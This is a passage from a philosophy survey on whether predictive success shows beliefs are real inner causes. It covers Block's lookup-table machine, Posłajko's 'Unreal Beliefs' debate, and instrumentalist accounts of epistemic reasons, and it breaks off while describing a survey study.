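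Fodor proposes to use "narrow" contents instead. A narrow content is a function that takes a context and gives the ordinary content the thought would have there. Jay and his copy share one, which gives a belief about H₂O on Earth and a belief about XYZ on the other planet. Jones and colleagues think we can describe narrow contents clearly enough, but suspect that states classified by them fail two of Fodor's own conditions. Fodor himself says that we can evaluate a thought only after fixing a context, which suggests that a narrow content is not true or false on its own. Jones and colleagues also doubt that common-sense generalizations would be largely true of such states. Fodor may be right that science needs narrow contents, but people don't use them to predict one another. This weakens the inference from the success of those predictions to the inner states he proposes.

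### The stored conversations and the body run from Mars

Other philosophers have tried to show directly that predictable behaviour isn't enough for belief, by describing things that behave like believers but aren't. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block considers the proposal that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

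He imagines programmers listing every conversation that someone could type in an hour in which at least one party always makes sensible contributions. They might base the sensible replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

1. The interrogator types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
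3. The interrogator replies.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on to the end of the hour.

The machine responds sensibly whatever the interrogator types, yet Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own ability.

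In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke imagines a body that looks like an ordinary person's, but a computer on Mars controls its movements by radio. The computer contains a vast but finite list of what a typical person with any given history would do in response to any given stimulus. We could predict this body from the intentional stance as well as we predict Jay. Peacocke uses it to argue that behaving like a believer is not sufficient for being one. Block similarly extends his own example to a robot with a stored response to every possible sequence of sensory inputs. He argues that programmers could in principle list all the inputs, because an intelligent creature could have senses that register only finitely many different ones, as a camera does if it takes pictures made of black and white dots.

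Dennett could attribute the puppets' beliefs to their Martian controllers, but if a stored list controls the body, nobody is making decisions while the body moves. Someone might still attribute the beliefs to whoever wrote the list, but Block points out that such a list could logically come into existence without programmers. With no one else to attribute the beliefs to, a defender of Dennett's official theory would have to say that the machine has beliefs, or add a condition about how it works.

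### How big the table would be

Suppose that a conversation lasts only 100 words, and that each word can be any of 10,000. The number of possible strings is

(10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole string, the table would need the atoms of 10³²⁰ such universes.

Most of these strings are gibberish, and the machine doesn't need to produce any gibberish itself. This reduces the number of strings less than one might expect, because the interrogator can type anything and the machine must have an answer ready. If 50 of the 100 words are the interrogator's, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences of those words. The interrogator's first 20 words alone allow 10⁸⁰.

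Block's own estimate is even larger. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He suggests some ways to reduce storage, such as storing a shared opening only once or limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. Limiting the vocabulary would still leave about 10¹⁴⁶ possible sequences for the interrogator's 50 words.

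Block argues that the machine only has to be possible in principle, against the objection that a theory of belief can ignore a machine nobody could build. The proposal he attacks is about what intelligence is, so a single conceivable thing that has the capacity without the intelligence refutes it, just as we could refute a definition of life by showing that it would make paper clips alive. He adds that the machine may not break any law of nature, since physics does not rule out infinitely divisible matter that could store any amount of information in a small space.

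Whether this answer works against Dennett depends on how much he claims. If he claims that being a believer is just being predictable from the intentional stance, an imaginary counterexample is a fair objection. But a weaker claim survives because of the numbers involved. In a universe like ours, nothing could hold long, unrestricted conversations by looking up whole exchanges, so anything that holds them must work out its answers in some other way. Behaviour can therefore be excellent evidence about what goes on inside a thing, even if having beliefs involves more than behaviour.

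Someone might try to exclude the machine by requiring that a thinker avoid this explosive growth in what it has to store or search. Block replies that this is already a condition on inner processing, so adding it concedes his point. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence. If he is right, the machine isn't a counterexample, though his reply would need to work for Block's robot as well as the typing machine.

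Even if Block's argument succeeds, it supports a much weaker conclusion than Fodor's. Block also imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He thinks denying that they are intelligent would be chauvinism. His argument therefore excludes at least one kind of inner process without requiring any particular kind. He says his machine lacks a certain "richness", but admits he can't say much about what this is. A creature could have this richness without storing a separate state for each of its beliefs.

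### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Superficialists don't look for such states. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Eric Schwitzgebel proposes that having an attitude is mainly a matter of having dispositions that match a stereotype for it, to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. The stereotype usually comes from ordinary ideas about the mind. Suppose Jay wants to avoid Sally. If he fits the stereotype for believing that she will be at a party, he would probably say she is coming if asked, feel dread on seeing the invitation, and be surprised to hear that she had spent the evening elsewhere. If he does most of this, he has the belief. If he says that she is coming but calmly buys a ticket, he fits the stereotype only in part, and there may be no further fact about whether he really believes it.

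Unlike Dennett's account, Schwitzgebel's counts feelings and private thoughts as well as behaviour that others can predict. This gives Schwitzgebel a possible reason to deny that Block's machine has beliefs, since it types sensible replies but presumably feels no surprise or dread.

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach objected to older theories of this kind that what people do because of one belief depends on what else they believe and want. In an example Posłajko borrows from Crispin Wright, someone who believes the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, or may plunge in happily because they like cold water. Nobody can list the behaviour that goes with this belief without mentioning other attitudes. The objection is very damaging to attempts to define belief in purely behavioural terms, but much less damaging to an account that allows the stereotype to include what a person wants, feels and thinks.

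Bruno Mölder gives interpretation a larger role. His ascription theory ties having a belief to whether someone could properly, or "canonically", ascribe it. He thinks the interpreter has to fit information from several sources together coherently, in a way that differs from case to case, and can't simply apply a fixed test. Posłajko asks whether this makes beliefs different in kind from boulders or only harder to identify. If they are only harder to identify, Schwitzgebel could agree. If interpretation helps to make it true that Jay has the belief, Mölder has to explain how. He can't say that whatever interpreters actually judge is true, because people often get one another's beliefs wrong. Mölder appeals to a "lightweight" kind of dependence, but Posłajko doesn't see how this would set the theory apart.

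### Posłajko: beliefs exist but are not real

Posłajko is a superficialist too, but he thinks most people have a mistaken idea of what beliefs are. In his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), he claims that beliefs exist but are not real. In 2025, the journal *Studia Semiotyczne* published a special issue on the book, also titled *Unreal Beliefs*, with ten papers by critics and his reply to them.

Posłajko uses "exist" in an undemanding sense. Beliefs exist because some belief ascriptions are true, just as chairs exist because it is true that some things are chairs. For beliefs to be real, they would have to form a natural kind, a category that reflects a division in nature and doesn't just suit our purposes. Philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural, so he tries several tests.

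David Lewis's test is the strictest, because it requires a natural kind to be reducible to fundamental physical properties. Belief is unlikely to pass if creatures with very different internal structures can believe the same thing. Richard Boyd is more permissive and counts a category as natural if its members share a cluster of properties and some mechanism keeps the cluster together. Muhammad Ali Khalidi defines natural kinds by their place in causal relations. Posłajko takes both Boyd's and Khalidi's accounts to require that a natural kind be "projectible", meaning that what we discover about some members gives us reason to expect the same of others.

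Functional categories can pass this test. Posłajko gives predators as a likely example, since they seem to have much in common besides hunting other animals. Valves fail because they come in many types, and we can say nothing substantial about all of them beyond their definition. He thinks belief is more like the category of heads of state. Plenty of people are heads of state, and diplomats have good reasons to single them out. But some hold nearly dictatorial powers and others are mostly ceremonial, and there seem to be no interesting general truths about them.

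He thinks belief fails the test for the reason Wright's bathers illustrate. People who believe the sea is cold may do almost anything about it, so he doubts that they share much besides a tendency to say so or nod when someone else does. He also suggests that explicit belief ascriptions add little to our ability to predict one another, and that we predict one another mostly through processes we don't put into words.

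This goes too far. The bathers show that one belief predicts little by itself, but neither Fodor nor Dennett predicts behaviour that way. If we also know that a swimmer hates cold water, we can predict fairly well what she will do. The Earthling who overheard Mrs Gardner's telephone call could hardly have predicted what her husband would do without ascribing beliefs and desires to him.

A better reply for Posłajko is that such forecasts don't depend on any surprising truth about belief. The meanings of "believe" and "want" come close to guaranteeing that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Finding this true of one more person would be like finding that one more valve controls a flow. To show that belief is projectible, a realist would need discoveries that go beyond the meaning of the word. Psychologists who study common errors of reasoning may have some, if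 people with the same beliefs regularly miss the same conclusions.

Posłajko accepts that the question is empirical. He argues that realists make the larger claim, and that we should reject it until they produce evidence. Witold Hensel objects that we don't yet know which categories will turn out to be projectible. He also thinks the more generous tests admit categories that depend partly on convention, so that passing one would hardly show that belief is real. Both points weaken Posłajko's conclusion, but his claim that many belief ascriptions are true does not depend on it.

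### Can social practice make beliefs real?

Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, argues that the reasons to say socially constructed beliefs exist are also reasons to call them real, even by Posłajko's definition. Categories that people construct through their own practices, such as money, can still support predictions. Curry thinks we construct beliefs by interpreting one another, and that beliefs then play a distinctive causal role. Tad Zawidzki, who treats belief as something like a public commitment, takes a similar view.

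Suppose Jay tells his friends that Sally will be at the party. They now expect him to stay away, and will tease him or ask for an explanation if he turns up. This pressure makes him more likely to act as someone with that belief would. His friends can predict his behaviour partly because they have ascribed the belief to him.

Posłajko agrees that being a believer is a social role, but thinks it is a thin one. We readily excuse people who don't act as expected, because they may be weak-willed, have eccentric desires or assume something unusual. He also accuses Curry of confusing two questions, whether we can ascribe something truly and whether the category is projectible. Curry compares belief with race, and holds that if no generalizations about racial groups are true, ascriptions of race are never correct. Heads of state are a good counterexample to this reasoning, because some people plainly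 are heads of state, whether or not they have anything else in common.

The other question, whether beliefs are a social kind of the sort Curry describes, remains open. Posłajko admits he has no conclusive proof that they aren't, and says his critics have offered mainly optimism. The answer depends on how strongly social pressure shapes behaviour. Curry's account would gain support if people acted much more consistently with the beliefs they have announced than with those they have kept to themselves.

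### What remains of inner causes

Nobody in this debate denies that people's behaviour has inner causes. Posłajko explicitly accepts that inner functional states produce it, but denies that these states match the beliefs we ascribe. Horowitz disagrees in part. He thinks belief-talk succeeds because it tracks inner states that have a logical structure and cause behaviour, but that these states have no content, so we are wrong to think they are about anything. Posłajko grants that such structures might exist, but thinks it would take extraordinary evidence to show that they mirror the sentences we use to ascribe beliefs.

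Horowitz also considers dividing beliefs more finely, so that two people whose behaviour differs also differ in what they believe. Posłajko replies that this risks being circular. If we use people's behavioural dispositions to decide which beliefs they have, we can't treat it as a discovery that those beliefs explain the dispositions. He also doubts that there is a principled point at which to stop dividing. He believed that Birmingham is north of Oxford before he had visited either city, still believed it afterwards, and believes it now that his memories are fading. If we divide beliefs finely enough, these might be three different beliefs.

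In the special issue, only Piotr Kozak argues that beliefs are inner representations that cause behaviour, and he bases this on how norms guide reasoning, not on predictive success. Most of the other contributors think that statements about beliefs can be true without referring to such causes.

### Belief-talk as a useful fiction

Mental fictionalists, such as Tamás Demeter and Adam Toon, think belief-talk is useful in the way a story or metaphor can be. They think we talk about people much as Dennett's electrician talked about lightning. In Toon's version, we speak as if people had an inner world of representations, like notes in a notebook. On this view, saying "Jay believes that Sally will be at the party" helps us understand and predict Jay, even though there is no such note in his head.

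The best-known worry about this view is that it refutes itself. Treating a statement as fiction seems to require a different attitude from the one we take to a factual report. We pretend that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, but believe that Baker Street is in London. Pretending and believing are both attitudes toward propositions. If there are no such attitudes, nobody can pretend that there are, and the fictionalist can't explain what people are doing when they talk about beliefs. According to Studia Semiotyczne, Posłajko makes this objection in his book and presents his own view as a way to avoid it.

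A fictionalist could answer by describing pretence without mentioning attitudes. Children who gallop about on broomsticks treat them as horses, and we might be able to say what this involves by describing what they do and which moves their game allows. Fictionalists could describe belief-talk as a similar practice, with its own rules for when to say that someone believes something.

If, as this answer implies, a certain pattern of conduct is enough for really pretending, it is hard to see why another pattern should not be enough for really believing. Schwitzgebel could describe belief in the same way that the fictionalist describes pretence. To resist this, fictionalists have to show that "believes", taken literally, means something more demanding than "pretends", such as being in an inner state with content. Their view therefore depends heavily on what people ordinarily mean when they talk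 about beliefs.

### Do ordinary speakers take beliefs to be causes?

Posłajko thinks they do. In his account, people use surface evidence, such as what someone says and does, to decide whether that person has a belief. They then tend to infer that something stored inside the person, ready to become active, causes the behaviour. He thinks the first step is usually sound but the second is a mistake, so he wants to revise the concept of belief rather than abandon it.

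His main evidence is how people use the word "because". People say that Mary quit smoking because she believes it is bad for her health, and he thinks the simplest reading is that her belief caused her to quit. Brice Bantegnie and Zawidzki reply that "because" doesn't always introduce a cause. For example, 7 is prime because it is divisible only by 1 and itself. Bantegnie also mentions a room whose temperature dropped because the kinetic energy of its air molecules fell. Posłajko answers that these are broadly a priori explanations, whereas the link between people's reasons and their actions is partly contingent. His answer works for the number but is less convincing for the temperature, since scientists had to discover how heat is related to molecular motion. But he is right that Mary could have had the same belief and carried on smoking, so neither example closely matches her case.

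Annemarie Kalis objects that we shouldn't read a theory of causation into an everyday explanation of why Mary quit. She also cites work by anthropologists and linguists suggesting that people in different cultures explain actions in very different ways, many of which don't seem to involve inner causes. Where Western speakers do talk of inner causes, she suspects the influence of philosophy and psychology. Posłajko speculates instead that these subjects flourished in the West because people there already thought of the mind as a hidden inner realm. He also points out that her evidence helps him against Fodor. If people in some cultures predict one another well without postulating inner causes, the success of such predictions is a poor argument for inner causes.

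Joanna Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, offers an explanation of why belief-talk sounds more committed to separate inner things than it is. We understand other people holistically and largely without words, but to tell someone else what we have understood, we must break it into separate pieces of language, such as "He believes that Sally is coming." This sentence seems to name such a thing because of how sentences work, not because the speaker thinks there is one. Posłajko accepts most of this and calls it a better description than the one in his book. But he maintains that people then reason from the form of the sentences, and so come to think of beliefs as states stored in the mind.

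So far both sides have relied mainly on examples and interpretation, and neither has direct evidence about what ordinary speakers would infer. The stored conversations suggest a way to get some. Block thinks it is part of our ordinary concept of intelligence that a thing's outward performance can mislead us about whether it is intelligent. If most people stopped saying that a machine believes things when they learned that it was only looking up answers, that would show they care somewhat about what happens inside it. That alone wouldn't prove Posłajko right, since people might deny that the machine has beliefs without supposing that real believers have a separate inner state for each belief.

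The outcome matters less to the theory of belief than to the question of whether most people are mistaken about belief. Horowitz, in *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation*, distinguishes two easily confused positions. "Belief non-realism" says that beliefs are not real in Posłajko's sense. "Belief anti-realism" adds that the ordinary concept represents them as real, so that nothing quite fits it. Posłajko accepts the distinction and agrees that someone could hold the first position without the second.

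His proposed revision would also change what belief-talk is for. Mölder asks what use it would have if we stopped treating beliefs as causes. Posłajko suggests that we would mainly use it, as we sometimes do now, to make sense of people's actions by asking which reasons justify them instead of what caused them. It would be strange to stop using it to predict behaviour as well, and he doesn't need to, because a regular pattern in Jay's behaviour supports predictions about him whether or not the word "belief" names the cause of the pattern.

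### Which claims each view accepts

The table compares these views and Dennett's on the four claims that the successful forecast about Jay might support. "Left open" means that someone who holds the view could either accept or reject the claim.

| View | Belief-talk is worth using | Belief ascriptions can be true | Beliefs are inner causes with content | Believers are subject to epistemic norms |
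|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor's inner-cause realism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Dennett's theory | Yes | Yes | Left to research on the brain | Left open |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositional account | Yes | Yes | Not required | Left open |
| Mölder's ascription theory | Yes | Yes | Not required | Left open |
| Curry's social kind | Yes | Yes | No, but beliefs have a causal role as a social kind | Left open |
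| Posłajko's view | Yes, with a revised concept | Yes | No | Yes, in the sense that we can judge people by them |
| Horowitz's view | Yes | Not as people ordinarily understand them | There are inner causes, but they have no content | Left open |
| Mental fictionalism | Yes | Not literally | No | Left open |

Posłajko thinks we can judge people's reasoning by standards of rationality, much as we judge their sentences by the standards of correct English. He regards the claim that people *ought* to follow those standards as a further and more controversial one. Fictionalists have a different problem with that claim. If it isn't literally true that Jay believes Sally is coming, it can't be literally true that he ought to give up that belief when the host rings to say she is ill. They would have to restate the norm as one about what Jay should say and do.

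## Cowie: reasons to follow the evidence come from its usefulness

Most theories of belief do not explain why Jay ought to stop expecting Sally once the host has rung to say she is ill. Cowie thinks Jay ought to because following the evidence is useful. His opponents, whom he calls intrinsicalists, think it is a basic truth that evidence gives people reasons for belief, whatever their goals.

### Why the older arguments fail to persuade

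Instrumentalists have often argued from naturalism, roughly the view that science can in principle study everything there is. Jaegwon Kim objected to naturalism about knowledge that science can describe how people form beliefs but can't establish what they ought to believe. W. V. Quine's answer was that the study of how to form beliefs is a branch of engineering. Given a goal, such as truth or successful prediction, which methods achieve it is a factual question. *Against universal epistemic instrumentalism* describes the promise of a natural metaphysics as perhaps the main motivation for instrumentalism.

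Cowie thinks this argument has little force against opponents. An intrinsicalist already believes in truths about reasons that science can't discover, so she won't see avoiding them as a merit of instrumentalism. She can also doubt that instrumentalism does avoid them, because it assumes that having a goal gives a person a genuine reason to pursue it, which Côté-Bouchard points out is highly controversial. Street would accept something like this assumption, since she thinks that reasons for belief depend on the believer's attitudes, but intrinsicalists reject her view too.

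Cowie also finds arguments from motivation unconvincing. The general idea, as Steglich-Petersen puts it in *Epistemic instrumentalism, permissibility, and reasons for belief*, is that it is hard to see why we should care about epistemic norms if they have no connection with anything else we care about. An intrinsicalist can answer that people may have reasons they don't care about. A cruel man has reason to help someone in pain even if he doesn't care about the pain, and she thinks evidence likewise gives people reasons for belief whether or not they care about it. To persuade her, instrumentalists need an argument that doesn't start by assuming that reasons depend on what people want.

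### The argument from coincidence

Cowie's new argument starts from two claims that intrinsicalists usually accept. We can set it out in six steps:

1. Forming beliefs in line with the evidence has great practical value.
2. People have reason to form beliefs in line with the evidence.
3. If this reason doesn't come from the practical value, then a habit that is very useful also happens to be one that people have independent reason to adopt.
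4. Such a match is a striking coincidence, and intrinsicalists can't explain it.
5. Instrumentalists have no coincidence to explain, because they think the reason comes from the usefulness.
6. So we should prefer instrumentalism.

Suppose a village forbids eating certain mushrooms, and every forbidden kind turns out to be poisonous. If the villagers insist that the ban has nothing to do with poison, we will want to know why the forbidden kinds are the poisonous ones. Cowie thinks intrinsicalists are in the villagers' position.

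Intrinsicalists accept that usefulness gives people practical reasons, but they think Jay has a purely epistemic reason to believe his host as well as a practical one. Willoughby argues that the extra reason adds nothing in the overwhelming majority of cases. He thinks usefulness alone explains why people would develop epistemic norms, keep track of who follows them and respect those who do. He also gives his own version of the coincidence, in which people learned to value following the norms because it was useful, and then, by luck, it turned out to be valuable in an unrelated way.

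Willoughby's version is easier to resist than Cowie's. An intrinsicalist can say that people learned to respect evidence because doing so was useful, much as they may have learned arithmetic through trade, but that this usefulness isn't what makes evidence a reason. Cowie's argument is about the match itself, however people came to notice it.

Cowie concludes that the responses open to intrinsicalists are inadequate. However, intrinsicalists have a fairly good response, which is that truth explains why following the evidence is both useful and something people have reason to do. Evidence tends to lead people to true beliefs, which are useful because they guide action well and are also the beliefs people ought to have.

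This makes the coincidence smaller but doesn't remove it, since we can still ask why truth, of all the features a belief might have, is both the useful one and the one with basic authority. It would be less of a puzzle if no other standard could have applied to beliefs. But if an intrinsicalist says that none could, because to believe something just is to take it to be true, she is explaining the norm by what belief is and no longer treating it as basic.

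Such an explanation may remove the coincidence without making reasons depend on anyone's goals. Willoughby describes a theory of this kind by Kate Nolfi, who holds that beliefs have a proper function, the one natural selection favoured them for. On her view, beliefs ought to conform to epistemic norms because they serve that function best when they do. If the function is to provide a map that guides behaviour, usefulness helps to explain both why we have beliefs and which norms apply to them.

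Willoughby objects that the function of something in his body needn't give him a reason. His body evolved to store fat, but he has plenty of food and would prefer that it didn't. This is a serious problem for Nolfi, but it has nothing to do with coincidence. The argument from coincidence therefore challenges those who treat epistemic reasons as basic, but it isn't enough on its own to refute those who explain them by the nature of belief. Cowie and Greenberg partly filled this gap in 2018 by arguing against building a norm of truth into the concept of belief.

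### What the norms require and why they bind

Côté-Bouchard's distinction between what epistemic norms require and where their authority comes from shows how much the argument could establish. He separates two theories that philosophers often run together:

- **Norm-instrumentalism** says that epistemic norms require, permit or favour taking the means to one's epistemic ends, such as believing truths and avoiding falsehoods.
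- **Source-instrumentalism** says that people have reason to conform to epistemic norms because, and insofar as, doing so is a means to their ends, whatever those ends are.

He explains the difference with a comparison from ethics. One person might think morality consists of God's commands, but that we should obey them because obedience helps people flourish. Another might think morality requires us to maximize happiness, and that we should do so because God commands it. God's commands determine the content of morality in the first view and are the source of its authority in the second.

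In the same way, someone could think that epistemic norms are instructions for reaching the truth, and that it is a basic fact that we should follow them. This person is a norm-instrumentalist and an intrinsicalist about authority. The argument from coincidence counts against their intrinsicalism but doesn't bear on their account of what the norms require. Someone else could think that the norms are duties to follow the evidence and avoid contradiction, whatever a person's epistemic ends, and that people have reason to obey them because doing so is useful.

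Côté-Bouchard counts Cowie as a source-instrumentalist, with one reservation. In a passage he quotes, Cowie ties the authority of evidence to the goals "that one possesses, or should possess". If Jay should have a goal because it serves others he already has, the theory is still instrumentalist throughout. But suppose a surgeon should want the truth about her patient because morality demands it, whatever she wants. Her reason to follow the evidence then comes from its usefulness for a goal whose authority does not come from usefulness. Steglich-Petersen accepts this for his own instrumentalism and admits that it may fit naturalism no better than its rivals do. Accepting it would do little damage to Cowie's view, since he doesn't rely on naturalism, and would help him account for people who lack the relevant goals.

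### The "too few reasons" objection

Thomas Kelly used such people in 2003 to press the most widely discussed objection to instrumentalism. In a passage that Sharadin quotes, Kelly says that he has no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was right- or left-handed, and no other goal that a true belief about it would serve. Yet he thinks that if he stumbled on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would have strong reason to believe it, just as strong as if he had gone looking for the answer. Nancy, who doesn't care what Delaware's official beverage is, seems to be in the same position when her reliable friend tells her that it is milk.

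Other people want to avoid the truth. In one of Kelly's cases, someone gives away the ending of a thriller to a person who is about to watch it. In Côté-Bouchard's version, Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and plans to watch the repeat after work. A colleague who thinks Max has already seen it shouts to him that a certain character died. Max would much rather not believe this, but he seems to have excellent reason to believe it.

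Sharadin presents the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. The reason to believe in line with the evidence is a reason for everyone.
2. It is an instrumental reason, which depends on a person's goals.
3. Instrumental reasons are never reasons for everyone.

Intrinsicalists reject claim 2. An instrumentalist has to reject either claim 3, by showing that following the evidence serves everybody's goals, or claim 1, by admitting that some people have no reason to follow it.

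The objection also bears on the argument from coincidence, which depends on a close match between what is useful and what people have reason to believe. If Kelly is right, people still have epistemic reasons in cases where following them isn't useful. But an imperfect match can still need explaining. If the village banned twenty poisonous mushrooms and one harmless kind, we would still suspect that poison was part of the reason for the bans.

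### Is true belief always useful?

The simplest way to reject claim 3 is to say that everyone wants true beliefs about everything. But Kelly doesn't care about Russell's handedness, which seems to refute this. Someone could insist that Kelly must have the desire because he plainly has the reason, but Sharadin points out that this is circular.

Kornblith's argument about the shopper with two toasters works better because it relies on whatever goals people already have, not on a special desire for truth. Robert Nozick made a similar but more cautious suggestion, that truth is useful for *almost* all purposes.

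A reason that holds in almost all cases is not universal. Mark Schroeder suggests a way to extend it to every case, though he does not fully endorse it. An error about something unimportant might lead to further errors, until a person is wrong about something that matters to her. If this can happen with any false belief, everyone always has some reason to avoid any false belief.

Sharadin's counterexample is a belief, held without evidence, that it rained in Paris on Napoleon's 22nd birthday. He imagines waking up with it, mentioning it to a colleague and dropping it a few minutes later when she proves him wrong. During those minutes he wants coffee. To get some, he needs true beliefs about filters, money and which shops are open, and he can't see how a mistake about the weather in Paris would affect any of them.

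A defender of Schroeder could answer that there is always some tiny chance of trouble. Willoughby mentions the possibility that Delaware's official beverage will come up on a quiz show with a prize of a million dollars. But if the chance of this happening to Nancy is one in a billion, her expected gain from knowing the answer is

$1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = $0.001,

or a tenth of a cent. Steglich-Petersen cites an objection by Tristram McPherson that applies here: almost anything we do has some minute chance of helping or harming some goal, and we don't usually think that this gives us a reason.

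The calculation also raises a problem about how strong Nancy's reason is. It seems strong because her friend is extremely reliable. If the reason came from usefulness, we would expect it to get stronger as the prize grew. But a larger prize would only give her more reason to find out the answer and remember it, and wouldn't make her friend's word any better evidence.

Kornblith and Adam Leite therefore argue that a policy of always following the evidence may serve Nancy's goals better than any other, even if believing her friend does nothing for her this time. Matthew Lockard compares this to rule utilitarianism, which judges an act by whether it complies with rules that generally produce good results. Côté-Bouchard notes that only source-instrumentalists can use this reply, because it justifies adopting the norms as a policy. Norm-instrumentalists need Nancy to have the relevant epistemic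 end in this particular case.

The policy would explain why her reason seems no weaker when the subject is trivial. But it has the weakness that critics have long found in rule utilitarianism. If Nancy could know that ignoring her friend would never leave her worse off, the policy's general success would not obviously give her a reason to follow it then. A defender can reply that people are bad at spotting exceptions, and that those who allow themselves some will soon allow too many. This is a good reason not to look for exceptions, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

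### Admitting the exceptions

Sharadin concludes that instrumentalists should reject claim 1. Most people want the truth about many things, and true beliefs about many others help them get what they want. The reason to follow the evidence is therefore so widespread that we almost never meet an exception, which leads us to assume there are none. He compares the exceptions to black swans, which existed even though they surprised early Dutch explorers.

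Cowie also has to explain why we still insist that there is a reason to follow the evidence even when someone describes an exception. Part of his answer is that we are probably right to be suspicious. It is easy to overlook a goal that a true belief would serve, so most supposed exceptions are not real.

The rest of his answer concerns the way people criticize one another. A chess player who ignores advice to castle can say she is sick of the game and would welcome checkmate. But someone who thinks the Apollo 11 landing was a hoax can't excuse himself by saying he isn't interested in the truth about it. Sharadin borrows an explanation from Sinan Dogramaci, who thinks we evaluate beliefs to get everyone to follow the same rules, so that we can rely on other people's conclusions as if we had reached them ourselves. A rule that stopped applying to people whenever they lost interest would be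 useless for this purpose.

This plausibly explains why our criticism ignores people's goals, but it means that in the rare exceptions we criticize someone for ignoring evidence that he had no reason to follow. Sharadin also accepts that an instrumentalist needs an account of evidence on which something can be evidence for a claim without being a reason to believe it. Many philosophers will find that account harder to accept than a few exceptions.

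Willoughby admits exceptions too, but has a better explanation of why epistemic reasons are so stable. He compares following the evidence with being healthy. Health helps with a career, a marriage or dancing, even for people who don't value it for its own sake. He calls it an "embedded goal", one that serves so many of a person's other goals that she has reason to pursue it whether or not she has ever thought about it. She may no longer want to go for a walk by the evening, but her health will still matter to almost everything else she wants.

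Some goals are more embedded than others. A prehistoric woman making a stone knife had no reason to earn money, but she did have reason to gather resources, as almost any creature with goals does. Willoughby thinks following epistemic norms is among the most embedded goals. It gives people an accurate picture of the world, prepares them for questions that may matter later, and keeps them in practice for when the stakes are high. It also earns other people's trust, puts them at ease, and helps with joint projects such as research. He thinks even coral has something like this goal, though it is less clear whose goals would count for a machine.

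Appealing to embedded goals also answers an objection from Lockard. If epistemic reasons depend on wanting true beliefs, anyone who has such reasons must presumably have concepts such as truth and belief. Yet young children and some animals seem able to believe things rationally or irrationally without these concepts. Willoughby gives the example of a child playing his first game of chess, who has reason to castle because he wants to win, even though he has never heard of castling.

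Willoughby says that an ordinary person in Max's position has many goals that following the evidence would serve. His example is that if Max refused to believe his colleague, the colleague would feel distrusted and might lose respect for him. This is a poor example, because believing the colleague would spare his feelings just as well if there were overwhelming evidence that he was wrong. Willoughby needs a benefit that comes from following evidence as such, and keeping in practice is a better candidate.

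He then considers an idealized Max whose only goal is to believe that the character survived. Willoughby says that this Max has no epistemic reasons. Most philosophers apparently disagree, but he thinks they are relying on a rule of thumb that works for real people and fails for someone unlike anyone who has ever lived. We use a similar rule of thumb about health. Parents make children eat vegetables without asking what the children want from life, but someone in unbearable pain, whose one remaining goal is to end it at once, may have no reason to be healthy.

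This is the most convincing reply for a defender of Cowie's theory. Intuitions about a mind with a single goal are weak evidence, and if people have stretched a useful rule slightly too far, we would expect a few cases where following the rule isn't useful. The harmless mushroom may be on the list because it looks like the poisonous ones. But the reply works less well for Nancy, who has ordinary goals. Neglecting one fact about Delaware has almost no effect on her ability to follow evidence, just as skipping one carrot has almost no effect on anyone's health. Willoughby can say that she has some reason to believe her friend, but he still has to explain why that reason seems so strong.

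### Permission instead of obligation

Steglich-Petersen thinks the objection exaggerates what evidence demands. Kelly assumes that good evidence for a claim always gives people a positive reason to believe it. In its strongest form, this is the norm that one ought to believe something if and only if one has adequate evidence for it. Steglich-Petersen prefers a weaker norm, derived from Daniel Whiting's work, that one *may* believe something if and only if one has adequate evidence for it.

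He argues for the weaker norm on the grounds that everyone has evidence for endlessly many trivial truths. In Whiting's example, someone who learns that her cakes are burning also has evidence that there are cakes, that the cakes are burning or Tolstoy wrote *Great Expectations*, and that no dancing monkey is singing the national anthem where the cakes are. She can't believe all such things, so she isn't required to, and she shouldn't believe as many as she can either.

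If so, Nancy's evidence permits her to believe that the beverage is milk but doesn't require it. People have a positive reason to believe what the evidence supports only when they have a practical reason to seek the truth about the question. Steglich-Petersen's example is someone with a chemical lawn-repair kit, who should find out whether it harms the environment before she sprays it on the grass. On his view, she can have a reason to find out even if she isn't interested in the answer.

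This explains the burning cakes better than it explains Nancy. The cook has never thought about monkeys, but Nancy has just heard her friend's news and has no reason to doubt it. It would be odd for her to understand what he said, agree that he is extremely reliable, and still have no opinion. Steglich-Petersen can say that this would be odd but not wrong, since most people can't help believing what a reliable friend tells them.

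The prohibition is harder to explain. Under the weaker norm, Nancy is not permitted to believe that the beverage is beer, because she has no evidence for it. An instrumentalist must explain why this norm binds her if she doesn't care about the answer. Steglich-Petersen models the norm on the general requirement to take suitable means to one's aims. In the version Côté-Bouchard quotes, people ought to ensure that if they believe something with the aim of getting the truth, they base the belief on adequate evidence. Someone who believes that a friend is loyal only because the alternative would devastate her may have no such aim. The requirement then doesn't apply to her belief, although she seems to be clearly ignoring evidence.

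### Do other people share Kelly's intuition?

Both sides rely on what "we" would say about Nancy, but until recently nobody had asked many people outside philosophy. Müller and Díaz (2025), in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, ran two online surveys, with 189 and 301 participants in the United States. Each participant read one of three stories: Nancy's, one about a woman who passes a sign naming the family that donated a tree, and one about a woman who overhears strangers settling a bet about the 323rd entry in a phone directory.

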